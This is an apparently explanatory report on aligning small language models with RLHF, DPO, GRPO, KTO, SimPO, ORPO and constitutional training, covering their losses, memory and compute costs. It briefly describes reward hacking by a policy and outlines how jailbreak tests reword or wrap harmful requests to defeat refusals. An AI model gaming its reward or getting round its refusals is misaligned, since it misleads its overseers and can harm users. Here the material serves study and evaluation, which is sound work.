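# RLHF, DPO and constitutional training for small language models: compute, memory and robustness

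## The three families of methods and the terms used to compare them

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. This pre-training teaches it grammar and a good deal of knowledge, but not to reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Most methods developers use to add those behaviours afterwards belong to three families. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a scoring model on people's preferences between answers, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of preferences with an ordinary classification loss. Constitutional training has a model judge or rewrite answers according to a short list of written principles, then uses the results as training data.

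A developer aligning a model of roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) on one to four GPUs usually has to choose a method in advance, whereas a large laboratory can try them all and keep what works. The methods differ in how many networks must be in memory at once and how much text the model must generate during training.

"Resource-constrained" describes two situations in this report. The developer may have little memory for training, which requires storing gradients and the optimiser's running statistics as well as the weights, or the finished model may have to run on a laptop or phone. A student who trains and runs a model on the same graphics card faces both constraints, while a company that rents a cluster for a week to build a phone assistant faces only the second. The choice between RLHF and DPO almost entirely affects training, since both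 can produce a network that is the same size and needs the same compute to run.

### Demonstrations and preference pairs

The usual starting point is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 training prompts for this step, with answers written by hired labellers. SFT is limited because the likelihood of individual tokens is only an indirect proxy for qualities of a whole answer, such as helpfulness or safety, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. It is also often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

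So developers collect preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the "loser"). To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about where preferences come from, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference in scores:

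$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

Human preferences do not quite fit the Bradley-Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, lists two violations. Preferences can run in cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), and different annotators can want different things. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues trained and screened agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the second problem is hard to dismiss. Bradley-Terry treats such disagreement as noise around a shared score. If the disagreement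 comes from two groups with opposite tastes, the fitted score will be a compromise that neither group holds. Classical RLHF and standard DPO both rely on Bradley-Terry, so this weakness is not a reason to choose one over the other.

### RLHF: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

RLHF turns the hidden score into an actual network, the reward model. Developers commonly take the SFT model and replace its final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to give winners higher scores than losers:

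$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, fitted by maximum likelihood, where $\phi$ denotes the reward model's weights. To get more pairs from each labelling task, Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. They used reward models of 6 billion parameters throughout, partly to save computation. The reward model was therefore far smaller than their 175-billion-parameter language model but more than four times larger than their 1.3-billion-parameter one, which is a concern for anyone working at small scale.

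The next stage trains the language model itself, known in this setting as the policy. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

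RLHF penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of answers it learned from. Without this penalty, the policy tends to find text that scores well but reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls RLHF "fiddly" and lists reward hacking among its documented failures. The best penalty strength, $\beta$, seems to depend on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used $\beta = 0.05$ as standard; runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models did better at a lower value, while runs with smaller reward models gained nothing from lowering it. A developer limited to a small reward model probably has to keep the policy closer to its starting point.

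The policy samples discrete tokens, so one cannot simply differentiate this objective. The usual method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). In each round of training, the policy generates answers, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value model, predicts the remaining reward from the prompt and the answer so far. The training code compares this prediction with the outcome to give each token an "advantage", a measure of how much better the result was than expected. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, making several passes over the batch before the policy generates new answers.

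PPO clips each step because several passes over answers written by an earlier version of the policy could change it a lot based on little evidence. If a token had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it, and the clipping range is 20%, the objective offers no further gain for raising it above 0.12. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, and the version with no restraint averaged −0.39. The size of that difference may not be the same for language models. The clip limits how far a single round of updates can move the policy from the one that wrote the batch, whereas the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model over the whole run.

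PPO usually uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model, which commonly starts as a copy of the reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model and instead compares each answer with several others to the same prompt.

### DPO: the same objective without the reinforcement learning

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) showed that one can train a model toward the RLHF objective without fitting a separate reward model or generating text during training.

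*The optimal policy.* Hold some reward $r$ fixed and divide the RLHF objective by $-\beta$, so that it becomes a quantity to minimise. After some rearranging, that quantity is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts, with

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

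The term $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $\pi^*$ directly is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer.

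*The reward, solved for.* Take logarithms and rearrange:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward can now be read off from the policy that is optimal for it, apart from the unknown last term.

*Substitution into Bradley-Terry.* Put this expression in place of both scores:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log Z(x)\Big)$$

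*Cancellation.* Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the two $Z(x)$ terms are equal and vanish. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Write the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi^*$ stood, fit by maximum likelihood, and the DPO loss appears:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

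The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward model's score. This is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and training has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser. The implied preference for the winner is then only about 53%. To reach 88%, the two log-ratios must differ by 20. Because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, a change of about 10% per token is enough to produce that difference in an answer of 200 tokens. The loss also puts more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

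DPO and PPO are still not interchangeable in practice. The derivation describes the optimum, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can take any form, but real training uses a limited set of preference pairs and stops before reaching the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi argue that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and does not actively constrain the policy during training, which they say is why DPO overfits more easily.

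DPO and PPO also learn from different text. Basic DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of answers, which another model may have written. PPO is online because its answers come from the current policy. When the model that wrote the answers in the preference data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise running SFT on the preferred answers first, so that the reference model more closely resembles it. A recent overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), concludes that DPO is simpler and often strong, but that carefully tuned online PPO can beat it on harder preference data.

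DPO has several close relatives, each of which changes one part of the recipe:

- Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that aims at a fixed margin, to curb overfitting.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a "good" or "bad" label on single answers.
- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) does without the reference model and divides log-probabilities by answer length.
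- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also drops the reference model, and folds SFT and preference learning into one stage.

### Constitutional training: critique, revision and AI preferences

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. The only human guidance on harm came from short written principles, 16 for each of two training stages, and a few worked examples in the prompts.

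The critique-and-revision stage starts from a model that is already helpful, even when a request is harmful. If asked for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it names an app. A script then prompts the model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and next to rewrite the answer without the harm. This cycle repeats, four times per prompt in the original work, with a principle drawn at random each time. Finally, the developers run SFT on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that the model stays useful. Bai and colleagues found that including the critique, rather than asking for the revision directly, improved the harmlessness scores of their smaller models but made no noticeable difference to the large ones.

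In the preference stage, the model from the critique-and-revision stage generates two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives both as options A and B, together with a principle such as "choose the less harmful response". The probabilities it assigns to the two letters become the preference label, which is called AI feedback. Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 such comparisons and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so even the original method used many human labels. They then trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against it. They write that the pipeline from the labels onward "is exactly the same as RLHF".

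That remark settles a common confusion. A constitution changes where the training signal comes from. PPO and DPO are ways of optimising a policy once the signal exists, and either will accept labels from people or from a model. Researchers have tried all four combinations. Ouyang and colleagues used human preferences with PPO, and Rafailov and colleagues human preferences with DPO. Bai and colleagues joined principles to reinforcement learning. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, followed their two stages on Llama 3-8B, an open model of 8 billion parameters, but put DPO in place of PPO. (Zhang describes the reference model as typically a periodically updated copy of the policy; in the DPO derivation it stays fixed.)

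Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) extended the recipe in *Open Character Training*. They wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements for models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the constitution to a larger teacher model and used its answers as the winners for DPO. The losers were the small model's own answers, written without the constitution. No judge compares the answers, because the label depends only on which model wrote them. The small model then wrote 12,000 texts reflecting on its character or talking with itself, and was trained on these with SFT as the last step.

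A developer therefore has to choose both a source of labels and an optimiser, rather than choosing between DPO and a constitution. This distinction also limits what an experiment can establish. Zhang compared the constitutional model with a baseline that had received only SFT on general instructions. That comparison measures what the whole pipeline added, but does not show whether DPO on human labels, or PPO on the same AI labels, would have done better.

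Using a larger model to help train a small one also makes compute and memory requirements harder to assess. Zhang used GPT-4o to choose between answers, and Maiya and colleagues used a teacher model larger than any of their students. Much of the computation in "small-model" constitutional training may therefore happen on someone else's hardware.

### LoRA and quantisation

Two techniques reduce memory under any of these methods. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. Where the model has a weight matrix $W$, it uses

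$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

instead, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The rank $r$ sets the size of the addition, and $\alpha$ its strength. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 64 the added matrices have about 524,000, or 3%. Only these need gradients and optimiser statistics. Maiya and colleagues used rank 64 for both their DPO and their SFT. The frozen weights still occupy memory, however, and every token still passes through all of them. Once training ends, one can add $BA$ into $W$, which leaves a model of the original size. LoRA thus helps with training and does nothing to shrink the finished product.

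Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter but introduces rounding errors. During training, a developer can quantise the frozen weights and keep the LoRA matrices at higher precision. After training, quantisation makes the model small enough for devices with limited memory, but rounding changes the weights that alignment adjusted. A safety score measured at 16 bits may therefore not hold at 4 bits, so the 4-bit model needs to be tested separately.

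### Three tests that share the name "robustness"

Papers on alignment use the word "robust" for several different measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest test is to give the model a fixed list of plainly worded harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Zhang reports an "attack success rate" of this kind on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. Despite the name, the test includes no attempts to get around the model's refusals. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, and Bai and colleagues make the same point about an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know". The rate therefore means little without a measure of helpfulness.

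Another test measures performance under distribution shift, when a model faces topics, tasks or judges that its training data did not cover. The generalisation gap is the score on the training domain minus the score on the new one. To measure this gap for reward models, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the unseen group with 69.6%, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. This suggests that reward models can generalise to new judges from the same pool of contractors. The experiment did not test how a model trained on chat will handle medical questions, or how it will respond to deliberate attempts to make it fail.

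Somebody is trying in tests with prompts optimised to defeat refusals, often called jailbreaks. The attacker takes a harmful request and rewords it, wraps it in a story or adds a string of characters that a search program has found, and keeps going until something works. In symbols, let $h$ equal 1 when the model gives a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, let $x$ be a request, and let $T$ be the set of changes the attacker may try:

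$$\text{plain rate}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x)\big], \qquad \text{rate under attack}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{t\in T}h\big(t(x)\big)\Big]$$

If the attacker may leave the request unchanged, the rate under attack is always at least as high as the rate without an attack, and it can be far higher for a model that has learned to refuse only familiar wordings. "Adversarial" can also describe tests of something other than refusals. Maiya and colleagues used adversarial prompts to try to break a trained persona, such as sarcasm or poetic speech, and resistance to those prompts is poor evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. Attack success rates in jailbreak tests also depend on $T$ and on how long the attacker searches, so two rates are comparable only when the tests used the same attacks and the same search effort.

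## Worked example: what each method needs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model

PPO keeps four networks in memory and DPO keeps two, but memory use depends mostly on how many networks a method trains, because a network in training takes about eight times as much memory as a frozen one of the same size. The figures for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy show which methods fit on which hardware, and which save memory by doing more computation.

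The loss determines which networks a method has to run, so the calculation starts with the losses of GRPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO.

### The losses of GRPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO

*GRPO* samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and scores them all. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

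Every token in the answer gets this same advantage, whereas PPO uses its value model to estimate a separate one for each token. If one answer out of eight scores 1 and the others score 0, the good answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the policy, although the group took as much compute to generate as any other.

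Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents the method for TRL, an open-source training library that the company maintains. In its notation, slightly adapted, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=-\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping is the same as in PPO, and without the value model only the reference and reward models remain besides the policy. The reward can also come from an ordinary program, such as one that checks the answer to a sum, in which case there is no reward model either. That works well for mathematics, but nobody has a program that can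 check whether an answer is tactful.

For *KTO*, which needs only a good-or-bad label on each answer, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[w(y)\,(1-v(x,y))\big],\qquad v=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(\ell-\mathrm{KL})\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(\mathrm{KL}-\ell)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

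with $\ell=\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$. The KL term estimates how far the policy has moved in general. Training therefore raises the probability of a good answer relative to that general drift, and lowers the probability of a bad one. The weight $w$ corrects for having many more labels of one kind than the other.

KTO's data is easier to collect than DPO's, but KTO saves no memory because it also needs both a policy and a reference model. It can even be harder to fit on a small GPU, where a developer short of memory would otherwise process one example at a time. The trainer estimates the KL term by matching each prompt with an answer to another prompt in the batch, which is impossible with a batch of one. Hugging Face recommends processing at least four examples at a time and warns that accumulating gradients over many tiny batches doesn't fix a poor estimate.

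*SimPO* scores an answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy alone. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Only the policy appears in this formula. The margin $\gamma$ is how far the winner's score should exceed the loser's, where a score is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.4$, a winner averaging −1.0 and a loser averaging −1.2 give $\sigma(0)$, or 50%, even though the winner is ahead, because its lead of $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ only equals the margin. Without a reference model, the loss no longer measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

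TRL's DPO trainer has an option called "sigmoid_norm", which borrows SimPO's division by length. It probably won't save memory, because Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* groups it with the losses based on the difference between two rewards, and defines those rewards by comparison with the reference model.

*ORPO* adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss on the winner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{odds}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

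averaged over the pairs. Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the answer's tokens. A mean probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and 0.8 to odds of 4. The SFT term keeps the policy close to the preferred answers and the odds term separates them from the rejected ones. As a single stage, ORPO also saves the separate SFT run that usually comes before DPO.

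### Memory for weights, gradients and optimiser statistics

Developers commonly train with mixed precision, which means doing most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and keeping a more precise copy of the weights for the updates. The usual optimiser is Adam, which tracks a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. One trained parameter then takes up:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight,
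- 2 bytes for its gradient,
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy of the weight,
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages.

Each parameter in training takes 16 bytes. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight, because it has no gradient or optimiser statistics. A 1.5-billion-parameter model therefore needs 24 GB in training and 3 GB when frozen.

SFT, ORPO and SimPO load only the network they train, so they need 24 GB. DPO and KTO also load a frozen reference model, which raises the total to 27 GB. Because the answers in an offline dataset never change, a developer using DPO can run the reference model over the whole dataset before training, save one log-probability per answer, and unload the model, which reduces the total to 24 GB. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows how to load the reference model at 8 bits instead, which brings DPO to 25.5 GB.

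If the reward model is the same size as the policy, GRPO needs 30 GB: 24 GB for the policy and 3 GB each for the reference and reward models. PPO needs 54 GB because it also trains a value model, which takes another 24 GB.

PPO's memory use depends heavily on the assumed size of the reward model. The reward model can be larger than the policy, as it was for one of Ouyang and colleagues' models. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.5 billion, GRPO would need 41 GB. PPO would also need 112 GB for its value model, which would have 7 billion parameters as a copy of the reward model, bringing the total to 153 GB. A larger reward model therefore adds only modestly to GRPO's memory use but can change which machine a developer has to rent for PPO.

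At 7 billion parameters, again with equal-sized networks, the totals are 112 GB for SFT, ORPO and SimPO, 126 GB for DPO and KTO, 140 GB for GRPO and 252 GB for PPO. None of these fits on a single 80 GB GPU, but techniques such as ZeRO stage 3 can split the weights, gradients and optimiser statistics across several GPUs. Split evenly over four, PPO needs 63 GB on each GPU and DPO about 32 GB. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, even SFT leaves no working space on a 24 GB consumer card.

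LoRA changes these figures far more than the choice among DPO, KTO and ORPO does. If the added matrices have 1% as many parameters as the model, training them takes 0.24 GB for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The frozen weights take another 3 GB at 16 bits or 0.75 GB at 4 bits, so SFT needs about 3.2 GB or 1.0 GB. A 7-billion-parameter policy needs 15.1 GB or 4.6 GB. The 4-bit figures are slightly too low because quantised formats also store scaling constants and often leave some layers at higher precision.

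With LoRA, DPO needs no more memory for weights than SFT does. Switching off the added matrices turns the policy back into the model it started from, so one set of frozen weights can serve as both policy and reference model. GRPO still needs the reward model, which brings its total to 1.7 GB at 4 bits. PPO needs 2.7 GB if the value model also uses LoRA. But Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes its LoRA setting as applying to the policy. A value model that the developer passes in unchanged would presumably still train in full, bringing the total to about 26 GB. Developers who choose LoRA to reduce PPO's memory use may want to check this before starting the run.

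### Activations and the generation cache

The figures so far depend only on the number of parameters. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses to compute gradients. This memory grows with the number of tokens in a batch. Gradient checkpointing reduces it by saving only some of the activations, usually the input to each layer, and recomputing the rest during the backward pass.

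A 1.5-billion-parameter model might realistically have 28 layers, a width of 1,536 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. With checkpointing, it saves the input to each layer, which is $28\times1{,}536$ numbers per token, or about 86 kilobytes at 16 bits. TRL's DPO trainer defaults to eight pairs, or 16 sequences, per GPU and at most 1,024 tokens per sequence, prompt included. A full batch therefore has 16,384 tokens, and its saved layer inputs take 1.4 GB.

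The model's output takes up more than that. For every position, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. At 16 bits, these scores take 300 kilobytes per token and 4.9 GB for the batch. This is larger than the 3 GB reference model, and the backward pass needs more memory for their gradients. Liger Kernel, a set of GPU routines that works with TRL, can compute the loss in pieces, so the full table of scores is never in memory at once. TRL doesn't allow Liger Kernel to be combined with precomputed reference probabilities, so the developer has to choose one. At these batch sizes, Liger Kernel probably saves more memory.

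Shorter sequences are the simplest remedy. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* on memory, the trainer pads every sequence in a batch to the length of the longest, so one long answer can raise the memory use of the whole batch. DPO and SimPO also process two answers per prompt, so they produce about twice as many activations as SFT for the same number of prompts.

PPO and GRPO have to generate text, which requires a cache. To predict the next token, a model uses two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each layer. (The value vector is unrelated to PPO's value model.) Recomputing these vectors for the whole text at each step would make generation very slow, so the software stores them in the cache. The cache for the example model takes $28\times2\times1{,}536\times2$ bytes, or 172 kilobytes, per token. Many recent models shrink the cache by letting several attention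 heads share keys and values. A sixfold reduction would bring it to about 29 kilobytes per token.

Whether the cache matters depends mostly on answer length. TRL's GRPO trainer defaults to eight answers of at most 256 tokens each, and with those settings the cache for one prompt stays below 0.4 GB even without sharing. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also gives an example of training a model to reason, with 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens each. If all 16 reached the limit at the same time, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would need 15 GB of cache for a single prompt with sharing and 90 GB without it.

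### Arithmetic per prompt

For each token, a forward pass uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model of $N$ parameters therefore needs about $2NT$ operations to process an answer of $T$ tokens. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the layer inputs, so a full training pass takes about $6NT$ operations. These estimates leave out the prompt and the comparisons between tokens. In the example model, the comparisons would add about 3% to the forward pass for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

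SFT needs one training pass over one answer, or $6NT$. DPO trains the policy on two answers ($12NT$) and runs the reference model forward over both ($4NT$), for a total of $16NT$ per pair. Sample code for a DPO-style loss in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* likewise runs the policy with gradients and the reference model without them. SimPO and ORPO have no reference model, so they need $12NT$. If the developer computes DPO's reference probabilities beforehand, the $4NT$ is needed only once instead of on every pass. Over three passes through the data, TRL's default, this reduces DPO's compute per pair from $48NT$ to $40NT$.

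KTO needs more compute per answer than DPO. A training pass and a reference pass on the labelled answer take $8NT$. The mismatched answer used to estimate the KL term needs a forward pass through each network, which adds $4NT$. Two labelled answers therefore take $24NT$, compared with $16NT$ for a DPO pair.

For PPO, the cost of one rollout in units of $NT$ is

$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{generate}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{reference}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{predict value}}+\underbrace{6}_{\text{train policy}}+\underbrace{6}_{\text{train value model}}=20$$

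This calculation assumes a single training pass over each batch, but PPO is designed to make several. With $k$ passes, the compute is $(8+12k)NT$, or $56NT$ for four passes. The calculation also excludes reward model training, which requires $12NT$ per preference pair and happens once, before PPO begins.

GRPO has no value model, which saves memory and removes both value-model terms, leaving $12NT$ of compute per answer. However, it needs a group of answers to calculate an advantage. With eight answers, one prompt takes $96NT$, nearly five times as much as a prompt with a single PPO rollout. Eight PPO rollouts take more compute, at $160NT$, but they can cover eight different prompts, so a developer with plenty of prompts gets more variety per answer from PPO.

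These formulas give training times if we assume answers of 500 tokens and a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, which is plausible for data-centre hardware. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10,000 prompts would then take 7.5 minutes with SFT, 20 minutes with DPO, 25 minutes with PPO and two hours with GRPO in groups of eight. The PPO and GRPO times are underestimates because generation runs much less efficiently than training.

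Reinforcement learning runs also tend to be longer. Hugging Face used a million rollouts to test its PPO trainer on a 1-billion-parameter model, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run of about the same length on a 7-billion-parameter model. At $20NT$ each, a million PPO rollouts take eight times as much compute as three passes of DPO over 50,000 pairs, for the same model and answer length. The number of rollouts can therefore affect total compute more than the compute per rollout does.

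LoRA saves less computation than memory, because the forward and backward passes still go through all the frozen weights. It skips only the gradients for those weights, which reduces the computation for a training pass from $6NT$ to roughly $4NT$.

### The cost of constitutional training

In the critique-and-revision stage, the policy generates an answer, a critique and a revision. If each is $T$ tokens long, generating all three takes $6NT$ FLOPs and SFT on the revision takes another $6NT$, for a total of $12NT$ per prompt. The four rounds used by Bai and colleagues require nine generations, which raises the total to $24NT$.

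Ignoring the prompt is a poor approximation here, because the earlier text becomes part of the prompt. The model reads the answer to write the critique, then reads both the answer and the critique to write the revision. Reading those $3T$ tokens adds $6NT$ per cycle, unless the software keeps the cache from the previous generation.

In the preference stage, the policy generates two answers ($4NT$). A judge with $M$ parameters reads both, which costs $4MT$, and has almost nothing to write. DPO on the resulting pair costs $16NT$, so the total is

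$$20NT+4MT$$

per pair. If the policy judges its own answers, $M=N$ and the total is $24NT$. A judge of 7 billion parameters brings it to about $39NT$ for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. With a judge of 70 billion parameters the total is $207NT$, and the judge does 90% of the arithmetic. The judge becomes the largest expense once it has more than five times as many parameters as the policy.

The judge's compute is easier to manage than its size suggests because the judge labels the data only once. The labels stay valid through every pass over the data and every change to the learning rate or $\beta$. Training for three passes at each of four settings takes $12\times16NT$ of compute, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter judge used for labeling. Several small models can also train on the same labels.

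The developer can also run the judge on another machine or buy judging from a company that offers a larger model. A 70-billion-parameter judge needs 140 GB for its 16-bit weights, but it does not have to be loaded while the policy trains, so DPO still needs 27 GB on the developer's own GPU. A larger model can also write the critiques and revisions. It can even write some of the answers in the preference pairs, as in the work of Maiya and colleagues, though the pairs then contain text that the policy might never have produced.

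The training passes have to run on the hardware that trains the policy. So does most of the computation in PPO and GRPO, because their rollouts must come from the current policy and soon go out of date. If constitutional training uses PPO in its second stage, as it originally did, it therefore needs 54 GB and $20NT$ per rollout again, and also requires training a reward model. Some systems generate a critique for every user request, which moves the computation for critiques from training to every answer the finished model gives.

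### Why generation is slow

Generating an answer needs a third of the operations of a training pass over the same text, but it often takes longer. During training, the whole answer already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens together. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to produce them one at a time and read all the model's weights from memory for each one.

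If the GPU reads 2 trillion bytes per second, the 3 GB of weights take 1.5 milliseconds to read, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.03 milliseconds at the speed assumed above. The arithmetic units are therefore idle 98% of the time. An answer of 500 tokens takes at least 0.75 seconds to generate, whereas a training pass over it would take 0.045 seconds.

Generating several answers at once helps, because each reading of the weights serves them all. A GRPO group of eight still takes about 0.75 seconds to generate, and the training pass over the group takes 0.36 seconds. On these figures, the GPU would have to generate about 50 answers at once before arithmetic, rather than reading the weights, became the limit. But each answer needs its own cache, so a developer with little memory can't make the batch that large. Answers also differ in length, and in a simple implementation the short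 ones wait for the longest to finish.

Hugging Face says generation is often the main bottleneck in online training, and supports a faster generation engine called vLLM. When vLLM shares a GPU with the trainer, it keeps its own weights and cache there, and by default may use up to 30% of the GPU's memory. On an 80 GB card that is 24 GB, as much as the training state of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. A "sleep mode" moves vLLM's data out of GPU memory while the optimiser runs, but moving it back takes time.

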